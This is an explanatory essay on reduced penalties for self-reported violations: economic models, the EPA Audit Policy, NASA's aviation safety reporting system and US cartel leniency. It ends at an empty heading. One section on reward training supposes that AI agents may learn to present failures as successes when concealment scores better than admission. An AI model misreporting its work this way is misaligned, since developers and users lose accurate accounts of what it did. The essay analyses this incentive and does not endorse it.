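# Reduced penalties for self-reported violations, and whether AI agents could be trained the same way

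## Why would an enforcer punish a violation less if the violator reports it?

Enforcers in many fields punish a violation less, or not at all, when the violator reports it. A self-report is the violator's own account of the violation, given to the enforcer or a body the enforcer recognises. In the United States, a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA's confidential reporting system can avoid a suspension. A company that confesses to a price-fixing cartel can avoid prosecution, and one that reports its own staff's bribery to the Justice Department may never face charges. In the early 1990s, economists worked out when it makes sense for an enforcer to reduce the penalty for a self-report. AI developers now face a similar question about whether training should score an agent's admitted failure above a concealed one.

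Suppose a valve fails at a chemical plant on a Saturday night and solvent runs into a river. The staff replace the valve by Monday, and the manager knows about the leak but the regulator does not. If she reports it, the plant will certainly pay something. If she doesn't, the plant may pay nothing, or much more if an inspector samples the water or an employee talks. The law may also penalize her for staying silent. For example, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, cite CERCLA, the US statute on hazardous releases, under which failing to report a release can bring a fine or a prison term separate from any penalty for the release itself.

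### When a violator reports

Call the full penalty *s*, the penalty after a report *r*, and the detection probability *p*. The detection probability is the chance that the violation comes to light if the violator says nothing. A silent plant pays *s* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, so on average it pays *p* × *s*, the expected penalty. A plant that reports pays *r* for certain. A manager who cares only about expected cost therefore reports when

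*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

With a fine of 100 and a detection probability of 0.3, the expected penalty for not reporting is 30, so reporting is cheaper if its penalty is below 30. At exactly 30, the manager has no reason to prefer either option. Kaplow and Shavell assume, as is conventional, that she then tells the truth, but a cautious enforcer would set the reporting penalty slightly below 30.

The same condition gives the smallest discount that works, which is *s* − *ps*, or 70 here. Halving the fine to 50 would not be enough, because the manager would still expect to save 20 by keeping quiet. If more frequent inspections raised the detection probability to 0.9, a discount of 10 would be enough. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to criminal confessions, arguing that a suspect who confesses while the police have little evidence should get a large reduction, and one who waits until they have plenty should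 get a small one. They also think that reductions are often too small in practice, with modest ones offered even where the chance of punishment is far below one.

The highest fine that still makes reporting worthwhile can be above or below what the formula gives. It can be above because someone who dislikes risk might pay 35 to avoid a 30 percent chance of losing 100. It can be below because a report can cost more than the fine. Suppose bad publicity costs the plant 20 however the leak comes out. Silence then costs 0.3 × 120, or 36, on average, while a report with a fine of 25 costs 45. The manager stays silent even though the fine for reporting is below 30, the average fine for staying silent.

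### What the enforcer gains

Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that a discount can encourage reporting without making violations more attractive. In their model, people differ in how much they would benefit from breaking the rule. Someone who breaks it will then report or stay silent, depending on which has the lower expected penalty. He therefore breaks the rule only if his benefit is at least the smaller of *r* and *ps*.

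Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain between 0 and 100 from breaking a rule, with the gains spread evenly over that range. The regulator examines each firm with probability 0.3, always finds out whether it broke the rule, and fines it 100 if it did.

| Reporting penalty | Firms that break the rule | Firms that report | Firms the regulator examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount on offer | 700 | 0 | 300 |
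| 50 | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| 30 | 700 | 700 | 90 |
| 10 | 900 | 900 | 30 |

With no discount, the 700 firms that would gain 30 or more break the rule, and the regulator catches about 210 of them. When firms can report and pay 30, the same 700 break the rule because the expected cost is still 30, but now they all report and pay it for certain. That leaves 300 firms to check at the old rate of 0.3, so the regulator carries out 90 examinations instead of 300, with no loss of deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell prove more generally that for any scheme that examines people with some positive probability, there is a scheme with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost.

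A reporting penalty of 10 brings in 900 reports, but 200 of them come from firms that used to obey the rule. These firms have gains between 10 and 30, so they now profit by breaking the rule, reporting it and paying 10. The penalty has become a fairly cheap licence to break the rule, and the larger number of reports doesn't make it the better policy. It also wastes inspections. If the enforcer wanted only as much deterrence as a price of 10 provides, it could get the same behaviour by examining firms with probability 0.1 and save the rest of its inspection budget.

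The full fine of 100 still applies to violators who don't report. In the model all violators report, so none pays it, but without it nobody would report and pay 30. Kaplow and Shavell point out that threatening silent violators with prison can likewise sustain the reporting scheme without the state having to imprison anyone. They add that reporting benefits people who dislike risk, because they exchange an uncertain large penalty for a certain smaller one.

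Self-reporting lets an enforcer inspect fewer firms, but the enforcer must still inspect some of those that report nothing. If it stopped, the expected penalty for not reporting a violation would fall to zero, and firms would have no incentive to report violations that still carried a penalty when reported.

In a 1993 paper on pollution, the economist Arun Malik analysed self-reporting independently of Kaplow and Shavell. *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement* cites his paper, among others, for the finding that self-reports save monitoring costs by letting the regulator target its monitoring. A firm that admits a violation has already supplied what an audit would have found, so auditors can concentrate on the firms that claim to have complied.

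Early clean-up is a separate benefit of self-reporting, as the example of the solvent in the river shows. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) studies violations whose harm a firm can still reduce afterwards. A firm that stays silent pays for a clean-up only if the authority catches it, while a firm that has reported has nothing left to hide and can start at once. With a detection probability of 0.3, about seven in ten spills would remain if every firm stayed silent, but all would be cleaned up if every firm reported. This would reduce the harm to the river even if the number of spills stayed the same, and a calculation of inspection costs alone would not include that benefit.

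Early reporting matters, but a flat discount does little to encourage it, because a firm can wait until an inspection looks close and report just before. The business school ESMT Berlin describes a model by a researcher named Sun that addresses this delay with a subsidy for reporting. Sun assumes that only the firm knows of a violation when it first happens, so the firm alone decides how long the harm continues. The regulator inspects periodically, and the subsidy shrinks each day after an inspection, at a rate tied to what the firm could gain by waiting. It reaches zero at the next inspection and then returns to its highest level.

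### Where the savings run out

Self-reporting adds processing costs because the enforcer has to collect a payment from every violator, including the 70 percent who would otherwise have escaped. If an examination costs 10, each report saves an average of 0.3 × 10, or 3, in examination costs. But it also adds an average of 0.7 times the cost of collecting one payment, so the saving disappears once collecting a payment costs more than about 4.3. Kaplow and Shavell use this to explain why nobody runs a scheme for drivers to report their own improper left turns. The paperwork would be large relative to the harm.

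Self-reporting also saves little in traffic enforcement, because a police officer at a junction sees every illegal turn there, and the city needs the same number of officers whether or not a few drivers report themselves. The saving is largest when the authorities know that an offence took place and are looking for the person responsible, because one true confession ends the search. The plant on the river falls between these cases, since the regulator must examine each firm separately to learn whether a violation occurred. Cartel members face a further pressure that the simple condition leaves out, because each must worry that another will confess first.

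Examinations can also go wrong. Suppose the regulator's checks miss 20 percent of violators and wrongly find 10 percent of innocent firms guilty. A guilty firm that stays silent now expects to pay 0.3 × 0.8 × 100, or 24, so the reporting penalty has to fall from 30 to 24 for firms to keep reporting. An innocent firm expects to pay 3. Breaking the rule therefore costs a firm only 21 more than obeying it, which weakens deterrence whether or not the scheme includes self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell find that such errors increase the relative advantage of self-reporting, because the enforcer must examine more often to maintain the same deterrence and so saves more by not examining firms that report. If the reporting penalty fell below 3, innocent firms would do better to confess to violations they had not committed.

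In the model every violator reports, but in reality some do not. Kaplow and Shavell offer several explanations. The discount may be too small given the probability of detection. Violators may underestimate their chance of being caught, or may not know that they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is on the regulated list. Others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. A plant that discharges at night into a river nobody samples might face a detection probability of 0.05, and would do better not to report if the reporting penalty were above 5. A reporting penalty of 29 would persuade plants with an average or high risk of detection to report, but not this one.

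### More reports and fewer violations

Whether a regime of this kind works depends on whether it raises disclosure, meaning the share of violations that violators report, and whether it reduces violations. The invented firms above show that it can do the first without the second. Cutting the penalty for a reported violation from 50 to 30 raised reports from none to 700 but did not change the number of violations. Cutting it further, to 10, increased both reports and violations.

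The number of violations in that example is known because the example is made up. A real regulator sees only the reports and whatever its inspectors find. Suppose it cuts the penalty for reported violations, and reports rise from 100 one year to 200 the next. There may have been 1,000 violations in both years, with the share reported doubling from 10 to 20 percent, which would be a success on disclosure alone. Violations may instead have doubled to 2,000 with the share still at 10 percent, which would be a failure. Or they may have fallen to 400 with half of them reported, which would be a success both in increasing disclosure and in reducing violations. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would need to know how many violations went unreported, and nobody has that number.

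The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has an Audit Policy that lowers punitive fines for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. The agency cited the policy's track record as proof of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that firms had disclosed under the policy with those that the agency's ordinary enforcement had detected. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and disclosed cases were more likely to concern failures in reporting duties, such as missing paperwork. The comparison cannot show how many serious violations stayed hidden, since ordinary enforcement also misses some, but it gives good reason to doubt that a large number of disclosures means the policy is reaching the violations that matter most.

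A firm that has committed a serious violation might confess to a minor one in the hope that the regulator will then leave it alone. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to many kinds of violation and find that the enforcer should keep examining people who admit to lesser ones. Suppose a firm that reports the worst violation pays 30, one that reports a minor violation pays 10, and the most anyone can pay is 100. The enforcer should then examine firms that report nothing with probability 0.30, those that report the minor violation with probability of about 0.22, and those that report the worst one not at all. At these rates, a firm that has committed the worst violation expects to pay 30 whether it tells the truth, confesses to the minor one or says nothing, so it gains nothing by confessing to the minor one.

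Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that firms which voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their regulatory compliance and environmental performance. This bears more directly on the second question than a count of reports would. But the finding concerns facilities that chose to come forward, and a reduced penalty could also change the behaviour of firms that never report anything.

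### Training an AI agent by reward

The reasoning about fines also applies to enforcers other than states. Kaplow and Shavell mention employers who treat staff who admit to theft or drug use more leniently than staff they catch, and a developer that trains an AI agent also decides how heavily to penalize an admission. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting it. To train one by reward, the developer has it attempt a task many times. A scoring procedure, such as a set of automatic tests or a second language model acting as judge, gives each attempt a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical settings so that behaviour with above-average rewards becomes more likely and behaviour with below-average rewards less likely. Because the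 algorithm reinforces whatever has scored well, the agent does not have to work out an expected penalty, as the plant manager does, or even represent the reward. If failures that the agent presents as successes get past the scoring often enough to earn more on average than failures it admits, training will tend to make concealment more common.

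## How does NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protect people who report, and does protection bring in more reports?

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who uses US airspace. NASA cannot punish any of them, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can fine a pilot or suspend her certificate to fly. The FAA funds the system and offers the incentives to use it, while NASA operates it as a neutral third party, as NASA's *CALLBACK* explained on the system's fiftieth anniversary in April 2026.

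### One pilot's report

Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 11,000 feet, but the pilot enters the wrong altitude in the autopilot. She notices at 11,500 feet and descends. No other aircraft is near, but departing from an air traffic control instruction is a violation, and she doesn't know whether the FAA will pursue it.

That evening she files a report on the ASRS website. The form includes an identification strip with her name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her as a receipt, and keeps no copy. The FAA's advisory circular 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), sets out this procedure and the protections that go with it.

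NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. Both kinds also go to the FAA, and the reporter's name stays attached. All other reports go to an analyst, who may telephone the reporter for more detail. In 1979, about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The analyst then deletes everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA promptly passes the anonymous version to the FAA. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same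 time.

The FAA may still learn of the event from someone else, such as the controller or another pilot. It can then investigate just as it would if she had never written to NASA. It will not ask NASA for her report, and NASA would not release it. If the FAA finds that she violated the rule, she can show her receipt. The FAA then imposes no fine or suspension if she meets certain conditions, although the finding that she broke the rule can stand.

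### The use restriction and the sanction waiver

The pilot therefore has two protections. The first is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. The FAA says it prohibits using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in enforcement under the general operating rules for aircraft, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. The second is the sanction waiver, which spares her the fine or suspension even when the FAA has proved the violation with other evidence. The waiver is a policy in the advisory circular, and the FAA states there that the circular does not have the force of law.

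The use restriction keeps a report from making the pilot's position worse, but does not by itself improve it. If there was a 30 percent chance that the FAA would hear about the deviation from a controller, that chance is still 30 percent after she reports. The waiver gives her a reason to report because it removes the fine or suspension she would otherwise face if the FAA did hear. Unlike the manager of the chemical plant, the pilot pays nothing for reporting, so even a small chance of detection makes it worth filling in a form.

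Under this arrangement, the FAA does not know who has reported, so it cannot save on examinations as the enforcer in Kaplow and Shavell's model does. It still gets information about hazards, some of which it might otherwise never have discovered.

### Who qualifies for the waiver

The FAA says it offers the waiver because filing a report shows "a constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations. A pilot must meet four conditions to receive the waiver.

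The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". Without this condition, a pilot could climb above her assigned altitude to escape turbulence, file a report that night and face no penalty. The pilot who entered the wrong altitude didn't choose to break the rule, so waiving her penalty weakens deterrence less. It still weakens it somewhat, because the threat of a penalty can affect how carefully pilots prepare and check their instruments.

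A pilot can be refused the waiver without having intended to break a rule. *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes two disputes over violations that were neither purely accidental nor planned. Both reached the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals. The pilot has the burden of proof in these hearings. In one case, a pilot at an airport inside the restricted zone around Washington, D.C., allegedly asked the tower to confirm that his transponder, which transmits an identifying code to radar, was working. The tower had no equipment to check it, and he took off anyway, transmitting the wrong code. The NTSB thought that his actions did not appear deliberate, but it refused the waiver because he had chosen to fly despite suspecting a fault.

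In the other case, a controller told the pilot of a Cessna Citation jet to descend from 35,000 to 31,000 feet because of other traffic. The pilot objected that descending early would reduce his fuel reserves, and by the time he began to descend, controllers had diverted an American Airlines flight. The NTSB found his delay "deliberate and knowing". The FAA has also argued that a pilot who skips the weather and airspace briefing and then strays into temporarily closed airspace does not qualify for the waiver, because skipping the briefing was a choice. That reading would deny the waiver to many careless pilots as well as deliberate violators.

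The waiver also excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competence. The competence exclusion has a safety purpose, since a pilot who cannot fly safely is still a danger after she reports. NASA forwards accounts of crimes and accidents with the names attached, so it tells people not to submit them to ASRS.

A pilot does not qualify for the waiver of a sanction if an FAA enforcement action found that she had committed a violation in the five years before the event. This prevents repeat violators from escaping a sanction each time by filing another report. The FAA can make a finding even when it waives the sanction, so using the waiver once can rule out using it again for five years. This happens only if the FAA discovers the event, so a pilot can file any number of reports about mistakes it never discovers and still qualify.

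Finally, the pilot must prove that she sent the report within ten days, which she can do with the time-stamped strip. The deadline stops pilots from waiting to see whether an inspector calls before they decide to report. Until 2011 the ten days ran from the event itself, so pilots who didn't know they had done anything wrong could miss the deadline. Martin's *Time to file a NASA report* gives the example of a pilot who clips the edge of restricted airspace without noticing and first hears of it when an FAA inspector calls, often several weeks later. Many FAA officials would accept a late report in such cases, but they did not have to.

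The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2011) made this leniency official. The ten days now run from the violation or from the date the person "became aware or should have been aware" of it. A pilot can therefore report after the inspector's call if she had no earlier reason to know of the violation. The system probably loses few early reports as a result, since such a pilot knew of nothing to report before the call. The phrase "should have been aware" still leaves room for argument about what a careful pilot would have noticed. NASA's summary of the waiver gives the older limit of ten days from the event, and a pilot who meets that limit avoids the argument.

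### Why NASA receives the reports

Some airlines had earlier tried to collect anonymous reports of near misses, but these schemes failed because pilots feared that the federal authorities would punish them. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which made US air safety rules before the FAA existed, responded by granting immunity. This immunity was narrow, because the Board could still act on a violation if it learned of it by other means (FAA historical chronology, quoted in Brown, 2008, *FAA History Lesson -- February 23*). The Board's promise was closer to today's use restriction than to the sanction waiver.

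On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Investigators found that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction, begun to descend and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines did not hear about it, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. A national system for reporting near misses could have passed the warning on.

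In the spring of 1975, the FAA started its own reporting programme, which offered immunity for timely reports except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes and accidents. The programme attracted few reports. According to the chronology in *FAA History Lesson -- December 31* (Brown, 2007), the Air Line Pilots Association wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential. According to General Aviation News (2012), the response was poor because pilots were not going to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. Eisenbraun adds that pilots and others believed the FAA had manipulated or left out some of the information they had given it for a study of near misses in the 1960s and early 1970s.

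NASA already had scientists studying human error in flying at its Ames Research Center. The FAA signed an agreement with NASA in August 1975, and ASRS began work on 15 April 1976. James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, had insisted on strong immunity incentives despite what AOPA calls a "significant bureaucratic battle". The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA accepted minor changes, including removing airlines' names and aircraft models from the database.

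Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites. This is the most direct evidence that it matters who receives the reports, because the FAA had already offered immunity for a year with little response. But it is weak evidence, because the figure came from supporters of the system at a hearing on its future, and Eisenbraun gives no counts for the earlier programme. The pilots' and controllers' organisations also began to encourage reporting at the same time, which may explain some of the increase.

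Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the program's first three months, about 62 percent from pilots and other aircrew and 34 percent from controllers. More than 99 percent included the reporter's identity, although this was optional. Very few appeared to describe deliberate violations, but many described inadvertent ones. Reporters evidently trusted NASA with their names, but the figures do not show how much of that trust depended on the waiver.

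### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The immunity offered in 1976 was much broader than the present waiver. If anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved, except for the most serious conduct. A pilot could therefore escape discipline because her co-pilot or the controller had filed a report. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report was on file, and the FAA stopped investigating if there was one.

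In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish this immunity but keep the reports confidential. The FAA would still never see a report, but it could punish a pilot using other evidence. Bond argued that immunity was damaging enforcement. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and immunity had prevented another 116, or about a quarter of the total. Enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22 percent even though traffic had grown. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

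Congressman John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed how much of this damage came from immunity. He said about 28 percent of the blocked cases had stopped because the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45 days. He found problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. ASRS managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries and found that only 175 matched a report on file. Of those, 21 involved deliberate acts or other matters the waiver had never covered.

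The system was then receiving about 5,500 reports a year, so only around 3 percent concerned incidents that the FAA was pursuing. This suggests that immunity obstructed enforcement less than Bond feared. It also raises doubt about how many reporters needed immunity. Eisenbraun answers that people often cannot tell whether they have broken a rule. Without immunity, they might stay silent about any event that might be a violation, including many that broke no rule.

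The dispute also showed how easily people confused the two protections. John O'Donnell, president of the 30,000-member Air Line Pilots Association, objected that nobody would give details of an incident and then let the FAA "build a case against him". But under Bond's plan the FAA would have had to build its case without the report. Burton had warned Bond that pilots who already distrusted the agency might not understand the difference and would report less. Even a legally sound protection may do little to encourage reporting if pilots misunderstand it.

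After a congressional hearing, the FAA worked out a compromise with the system's advisory committee, and most of it survives in the present rules. The FAA wrote the use restriction into its regulations, as the section then numbered 91.57. The waiver was limited to people who could prove they had filed their own report, and the filing period became ten days. The FAA would still complete its investigation and could find a violation, but it would not impose the fine or suspension. At first, any violation found since the programme began in 1975 ruled out a waiver, which was much stricter than the later rule of looking back only five years.

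### The near-miss immunity of 1968 to 1971

An earlier program offers a better chance to study immunity on its own, because reports went to the FAA before, during and after it. From 1 January 1968, the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that many incidents might be going unreported because people feared enforcement. The FAA planned the program as a one-year study, and *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971. The FAA then let the immunity end because later reports had confirmed what it had learned from the 1968 data.

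Before the scheme began, reported near misses fell from 565 in 1965 to 463 in 1966, according to Time's *Aviation*, even though flight operations increased by 19 percent. *A Statistical Evaluation of Aircraft Collision-Hazard Warning System Techniques* (1970) estimated that 2,000 or more were reported each year while immunity was in force. If both sources counted the same kind of event, reports had risen to more than four times the 1966 level.

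Along with immunity, the FAA issued a new postage-free form, offered to withhold reports from the public on request, and asked pilots to report near misses by radio as soon as possible. Controllers also stopped asking pilots whether they intended to file an official report, which may have led some to forget to file one or spared others an awkward question. The agency was publicising a special study throughout 1968, and air traffic was growing. Any of these other factors could have changed the number of reports.

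Eisenbraun writes that the volume "fell dramatically" after the FAA revoked immunity, but he gives no figures. He also dates the revocation to about a year after the scheme began, but the FAA's circulars show that immunity lasted four years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012) lists 568 reports for 1980, close to the 1965 figure. NASA, which offered both immunity and confidentiality, collected 2,856 reports of near midair collisions from pilots between July 1976 and November 1978, according to Time's *NASA advises pilots*.

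| Period | Reported near midair collisions | Recipient and protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 565 | FAA, before its immunity scheme |
| 1966 | 463 | FAA, before its immunity scheme |
| About 1969 | Over 2,000 a year (estimate) | FAA, with immunity for everyone involved |
| July 1976 to November 1978 | 2,856, or about 1,180 a year | NASA, with immunity and confidentiality |
| 1980 | 568 | FAA, after its immunity scheme |

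These figures fit the view that protection brings in reports, but they were counted in different ways and cannot establish the size of the effect. The FAA's counts from the early 1980s were especially poor. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, explains that the agency's database held only reports that its inspectors had investigated, and that some reports never reached headquarters. After a consumer group obtained the raw reports, the FAA raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589. Before this, the agency had often cited falling numbers as evidence that flying was as safe as it had been before the 1981 controllers' strike, although near-miss reports had been rising. Bad record-keeping, as well as the end of immunity, may therefore have contributed to the low count for 1980.

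The FAA drew a lesson about confidentiality from the near-miss scheme, which had offered immunity but only limited confidentiality, since the FAA itself received the names. In its original circular for the 1975 programme, the FAA wrote that people's willingness to report depended "to a large degree" on its ability to keep them anonymous. It is hard to tell from this history whether immunity or confidentiality mattered more, because the FAA usually changed both together.

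Even a large number of reports can mislead people about where the danger is. The FAA found that most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 had occurred in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The NTSB examined the 38 midair collisions that year and found that most had occurred in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Pilots in busy airspace may have noticed more of their near misses or been more willing to report them. If the FAA had relied on the reports alone, it could have put its effort in the wrong places.

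### Reports since the waiver narrowed

Eisenbraun saw that the 1979 compromise could raise or lower the number of reports. Pilots who already had a violation on record had lost the waiver and might stop reporting. But everyone else now needed their own receipt, so the captain, the co-pilot and the controller might each report the same incident, when one report had been enough before.

Reports to ASRS grew over the long run. The system was receiving more than 5,000 a year in 1979, against the 2,000 its designers had expected. By 1997 the figure was about 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). In 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, a rate of about 132,000 a year, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body. This shows that reporting could grow under a much narrower waiver than the original. The figures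 are too many years apart to show whether reports dipped immediately after 1979, and they do not show what would have happened if Bond had abolished the waiver.

Air traffic also grew over those decades, and pilots became able to file online. Organisations can now send NASA copies of reports directly from their internal systems. Lawyers encourage pilots to file as a precaution. Martin advises AOPA members to send a report whenever something happens, because a pilot who has not filed cannot claim the waiver. That advice is evidence that the waiver motivates pilots to report, though it may also bring in many reports of trivial events from people protecting themselves.

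A decline can be just as hard to interpret. The ACSF runs a separate scheme in which employees of its member companies report safety problems. Reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and recorded regulatory violations fell from six to none. Members may have been flying more safely, winter may have produced more problems to report, or fewer people may have bothered to report them. AIN (2025) suggested that lower participation might be the more likely explanation, because reports to NASA and others had stayed high.

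In a more recent case, the FAA changed its rules to encourage air traffic controllers to report their own errors without fear of reprisal. The Durango Herald reports that recorded incidents, such as aircraft flying too close together, rose by just over half, from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, and barely changed in 2011, when there were 1,895. It also reports that the FAA completed a radar system in January 2012 that detects such incidents automatically, and that the count was 4,394 in the year to September 2012.

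The jump in 2010 is what one would expect if fear had kept controllers from reporting. The larger jump in 2012 suggests that they had still been leaving many incidents unreported, either because they were still afraid or because they had not noticed them. The FAA attributed the 2012 increase to better reporting and detection, and noted that high-risk incidents had fallen as a share of the total. According to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*, not all agencies agreed that reporting explained the increase, so the true number of errors may also have risen. Automatic detection at least gives the FAA a count that does not depend on willingness to report, which the earlier comparisons lacked.

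### Hazards and violations

ASRS reports have led to repairs and changes in procedure. In the system's first three months, NASA sent 130 alert bulletins about possible hazards and received 108 replies. In 70 of those cases, the FAA or another body had acted or was going to act, although in 19 of them work had begun before the bulletin arrived. Later bulletins led one major airport to resurface a runway that became dangerously slippery in the rain.

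One pilot reported to NASA that a controller had cleared him to descend to an unsafe altitude. He was flying by sight towards Las Vegas on a moonless night, and the controller allowed him to descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion. After descending, he asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely. His report was the second of its kind, and the FAA changed the procedure at Las Vegas after NASA alerted it. Punishing pilots who strayed from their assigned altitudes would not have revealed this hazard, because the pilot had done what the controller allowed.

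People already disagreed in 1979 about how much the system had improved safety. Its advisory committee praised it as a proven source of benefits but conceded that it had not yet caused significant changes in the organisation of US aviation. When the committee asked about safety benefits, the FAA's replies were largely negative, while the pilots' and controllers' groups pointed to many benefits. Accident figures do not settle the question either. Moore notes that there were 24 midair collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years, while reports of near misses were rising. None of these figures shows whether the waiver has made pilots more or less likely to break the rules.

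## How does antitrust leniency work?

Antitrust leniency gives immunity or a reduced fine to a cartel member that reports the cartel. A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing customers among themselves. If another member reports first, a company may lose its own chance of protection and face that member's evidence as well. A pilot's protection under ASRS, by contrast, does not depend on whether her co-pilot has also reported.

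Suppose the only two cement producers in a region both raise their prices by 8 percent in March. They may have agreed on the increase over dinner in January, which is a crime in the United States. Or one may have raised its price and the other followed, which is generally legal. The price lists look the same either way, and customers who overpay usually don't know anything is wrong. A manager who was at the dinner can describe what the companies agreed and hand over the messages that arranged the meeting. Because the offence is the agreement, one participant's evidence can help convict all the others.

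### Applying for leniency in the United States

Suppose a lawyer at one of the cement companies finds those messages. She contacts the Antitrust Division, the part of the Justice Department that prosecutes cartels, and asks for a marker, which holds the company's place in the queue. *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, requires her to report some evidence of an antitrust crime, describe the general nature of the conduct, name her client, and identify the product precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available.

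While the company holds the marker, no other member of the same cartel can get one. The lawyer can then interview staff and search files without worrying that the other producer will take the company's place. Without markers, a company that investigated thoroughly before reporting could lose its place to one that reported sooner with fewer facts.

Once the company has supplied enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. It normally issues the final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions of the other cartel members have ended, so the company has to keep cooperating for as long as the Division needs its evidence. Leniency means the Division does not charge the company over the cartel. Only one company per cartel can receive it, though a company that comes second may still get a lighter sentence by pleading guilty and cooperating.

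The conditions depend on how much the Division already knows. Type A leniency is for a company that reports before any investigation has begun and before the Division has heard about the cartel from anyone else. A company that meets the Type A conditions is certain to receive leniency.

A company that reports too late for Type A can apply for Type B, which remains available after an investigation has opened. It must be the first to qualify, and the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict it. Prosecutors alone judge whether their evidence meets that standard. They also decide whether leniency would be unfair to others, considering the company's role, its criminal record and when it applied. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning about confessions would suggest a discount that shrinks as the evidence grows. The US policy instead offers full immunity until the Division has evidence likely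 to convict and none afterward, though immunity is less certain once an investigation is under way.

Both types require the company to confess fully as an organisation and to keep cooperating. The company must use its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. It cannot have forced anyone to join the cartel or clearly been its leader or originator. This last condition prevents a company from organising a cartel and then getting immunity by turning in its recruits. But it also excludes the member that may have the best evidence, and the other members have less reason to fear betrayal by a company that cannot get immunity.

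Leniency applicants may face growing demands to cooperate. Hockeimer, Broz and colleagues (2025), in *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*, reported that the Division had signalled changes requiring applicants to testify before grand juries and at trial. Their testimony would help prosecutors convict the other cartel members, but having to testify could discourage some from applying.

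Since April 2022, the company must also report promptly after discovering the crime. That year's changes to the policy were the first since 1993, according to Price and Burnham (2022) in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*. Under the old rules, a company that found evidence of a cartel in its own files could wait to see whether an investigation looked likely, much as a pilot could if ASRS had no ten-day deadline. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, warned in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* that executives who sat "on their hands" could lose leniency.

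Under the Division's guidance, a company discovers the conduct when its board or lawyers first learn of it. The company can therefore still report on time even if a sales manager has known about the cartel for years. The duty to report promptly gives the cement company's lawyer a reason to act quickly, but it could discourage a company that has already delayed from reporting at all. If its directors heard about the cartel a year ago and did nothing, they may decide that the company no longer qualifies for leniency and stay silent.

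Protection for employees matters because the people who decide whether to report may have taken part in the violation. Price fixing can bring up to ten years in US prison, and the Justice Department considers individual punishment, including prison, the most effective deterrent to antitrust crime. An executive who expected to be imprisoned if the company confessed would have a strong reason to prevent the confession. Type A leniency spares current directors, officers and employees from charges if they admit what they know and cooperate, while under Type B the Division only considers protecting them. An executive is therefore safer if the company reports before an investigation begins.

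An individual can also apply for leniency without the company. She must apply before an investigation has begun and before the Division has received information from another source. She also cannot have coerced others or clearly led the cartel. If she doesn't qualify, prosecutors decide case by case whether to offer her immunity or an agreement not to prosecute.

### The 1993 reform

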